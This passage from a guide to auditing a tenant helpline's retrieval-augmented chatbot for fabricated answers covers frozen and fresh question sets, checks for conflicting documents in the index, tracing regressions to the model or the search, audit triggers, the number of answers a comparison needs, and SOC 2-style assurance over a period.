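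Each audit should include a frozen set of questions and a fresh sample drawn from recent ones. The frozen set is the same in every audit, so a change in its results can't be due to different questions. But an operator may correct the system's answers to just those questions, and the set will gradually stop resembling what tenants ask. The Stanford news audit used only fresh questions, 150 a day for 14 days, so no chatbot could have learned the answers in training. But a difference between two days' results might come from harder questions.

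Comparing the two sets can suggest why results changed. If the frozen results improve and the fresh ones don't, the operator has probably been fixing the system's answers to the test questions. If only the fresh results get worse, tenants may be asking about something new. Keeping the frozen questions secret helps prevent targeted fixes, and auditors should retire any question whose failure they have to disclose.

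An audit can reuse the same questions for years, even when the correct answers change. For example, the correct reply to "How long do I have to appeal?" changes with the handbook, so the auditors should label each answer against the edition in force on the day they collected it.

They also need to keep the retrieved passages. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (González and Díaz, 2026) found several cases in which an answer matched the reference although the retrieved passages contained contradictory evidence. A helpline that gave the right deadline from such passages might choose the wrong passage on the next run.

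Their framework can also find such conflicts before anyone asks a question. A language model reads each document and writes its facts as an entity, an attribute and a value, such as "rent appeal, deadline, 28 days". Software groups the facts that share an entity and an attribute, flags any group in which two documents give different values, and lists the documents responsible. The consistency score is

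1 − (groups with a conflict ÷ all groups).

The helpline's operator could run this check whenever the handbook changes, to catch an old page left in the index. A person would need to review the flags, because the matching ignores little more than differences in capitals and accents. The check would treat "28 days" and "four weeks" as a conflict, and would miss a real conflict if one page said "rent appeal" and another "appeal against a rent increase". González and Díaz tested the framework on small artificial collections, so it is unclear how many false alarms it would raise on a real handbook.

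The auditors can trace a change to its cause if they have records of the model version, instructions, index and handbook edition. Suppose the fabrication rate on the frozen set rises after an update that replaced both the model and the search engine. The auditors give the new model the passages saved from the previous audit. If the rate stays high, the model is the main cause, and if it falls, the search is the likelier cause. They should repeat each run, since chance alone can produce a small difference.

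The operator and auditors should agree in advance on what triggers a new audit. Any change of model, instructions, search engine or index should trigger at least a run of the frozen set. So should a change in the law or a sharp shift in what tenants ask about. After a small edit to the handbook, the auditors can begin with a smaller check. They relabel the saved answers on that topic to see which grounded claims are now contradicted, then ask the helpline the same questions again. A new audit should also take place on a fixed schedule, such as every six months, to catch changes that nobody noticed.

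Some topics need more frequent checks. In the EBU study, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. For a helpline, fees and deadlines are likely to go out of date much sooner than an explanation of what a tribunal is.

### How many answers a comparison needs

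Detecting a change takes many more answers than most audits collect. To compare two audits of equal size, each needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

independent answers, where *p*₁ is the old fabrication rate and *p*₂ the new one. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the audits have an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real.

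For a rise from 5% to 8%, the part in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.0736, or 0.1211, and the squared difference is 0.0009. The result is 7.84 × 0.1211 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,055 answers in each audit.

| True change in the fabrication rate | Answers needed in each audit |
|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 432 |
| 5% to 8% | 1,055 |
| 5% to 6% | 8,146 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,313 |

With 100 answers in each audit, the chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8% is about 14%. A finding of "no significant change" between two such audits is therefore weak evidence that the rate has stayed the same.

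The auditors need more answers when their questions are related. If they ask every question in four versions and the correlation between versions is 0.5, they need two and a half times as many, or about 2,640.

A frozen set lowers the number of questions needed, because the auditors can compare the two versions of the helpline question by question. Suppose the new version fixes failures on 1% of the questions and introduces failures on 4%, which raises the rate from 5% to 8%. About 430 questions would then be enough. The reduction disappears if the results on individual questions vary a lot by chance, and the conclusion covers only the kinds of question in the set.

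But frequent audits make false alarms more likely. If each of 12 independent monthly comparisons has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. A single alarm is a reason to collect more answers, but it doesn't prove that the helpline has got worse.

### Assurance at a date and over a period

Accountants have a similar problem when they examine a company whose systems change. Under SOC 2, an American framework for reporting on how service companies protect customers' data, they issue two types of report. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the company's controls were suitably designed on a stated date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often three to 12 months, and describes the accountant's tests.

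Suppose the helpline has a rule that staff must rebuild the index on the day they publish a new handbook page. For a Type 1 report, an accountant would check that the rule exists and would keep the index current if staff followed it. For a Type 2 report, the accountant would pick some of the year's new pages and look for evidence that staff rebuilt the index on the day they published each one.

A one-week hallucination audit is tied to a date, like a Type 1 report, but it measures the helpline's answers instead of its controls. It can therefore find fabrications that sound procedures failed to prevent, although it can't establish that staff will rebuild the index next month. For a helpline that gives advice all year, a better model is a Type 2 report that also covers answers. The auditors would label a random sample of answers from the whole six months, and check that the operator logged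 every change and ran the frozen set when a trigger required it.

Such a report still describes the past, and an average over a long period can hide a short failure. If the helpline fabricates something in 3% of its answers for 25 weeks and in 50% during the week after a faulty update, the six-month rate is only 4.8%, assuming equal traffic each week. The auditors should also report the rate before and after each logged change, checking enough answers from each period to detect a failure of that size.
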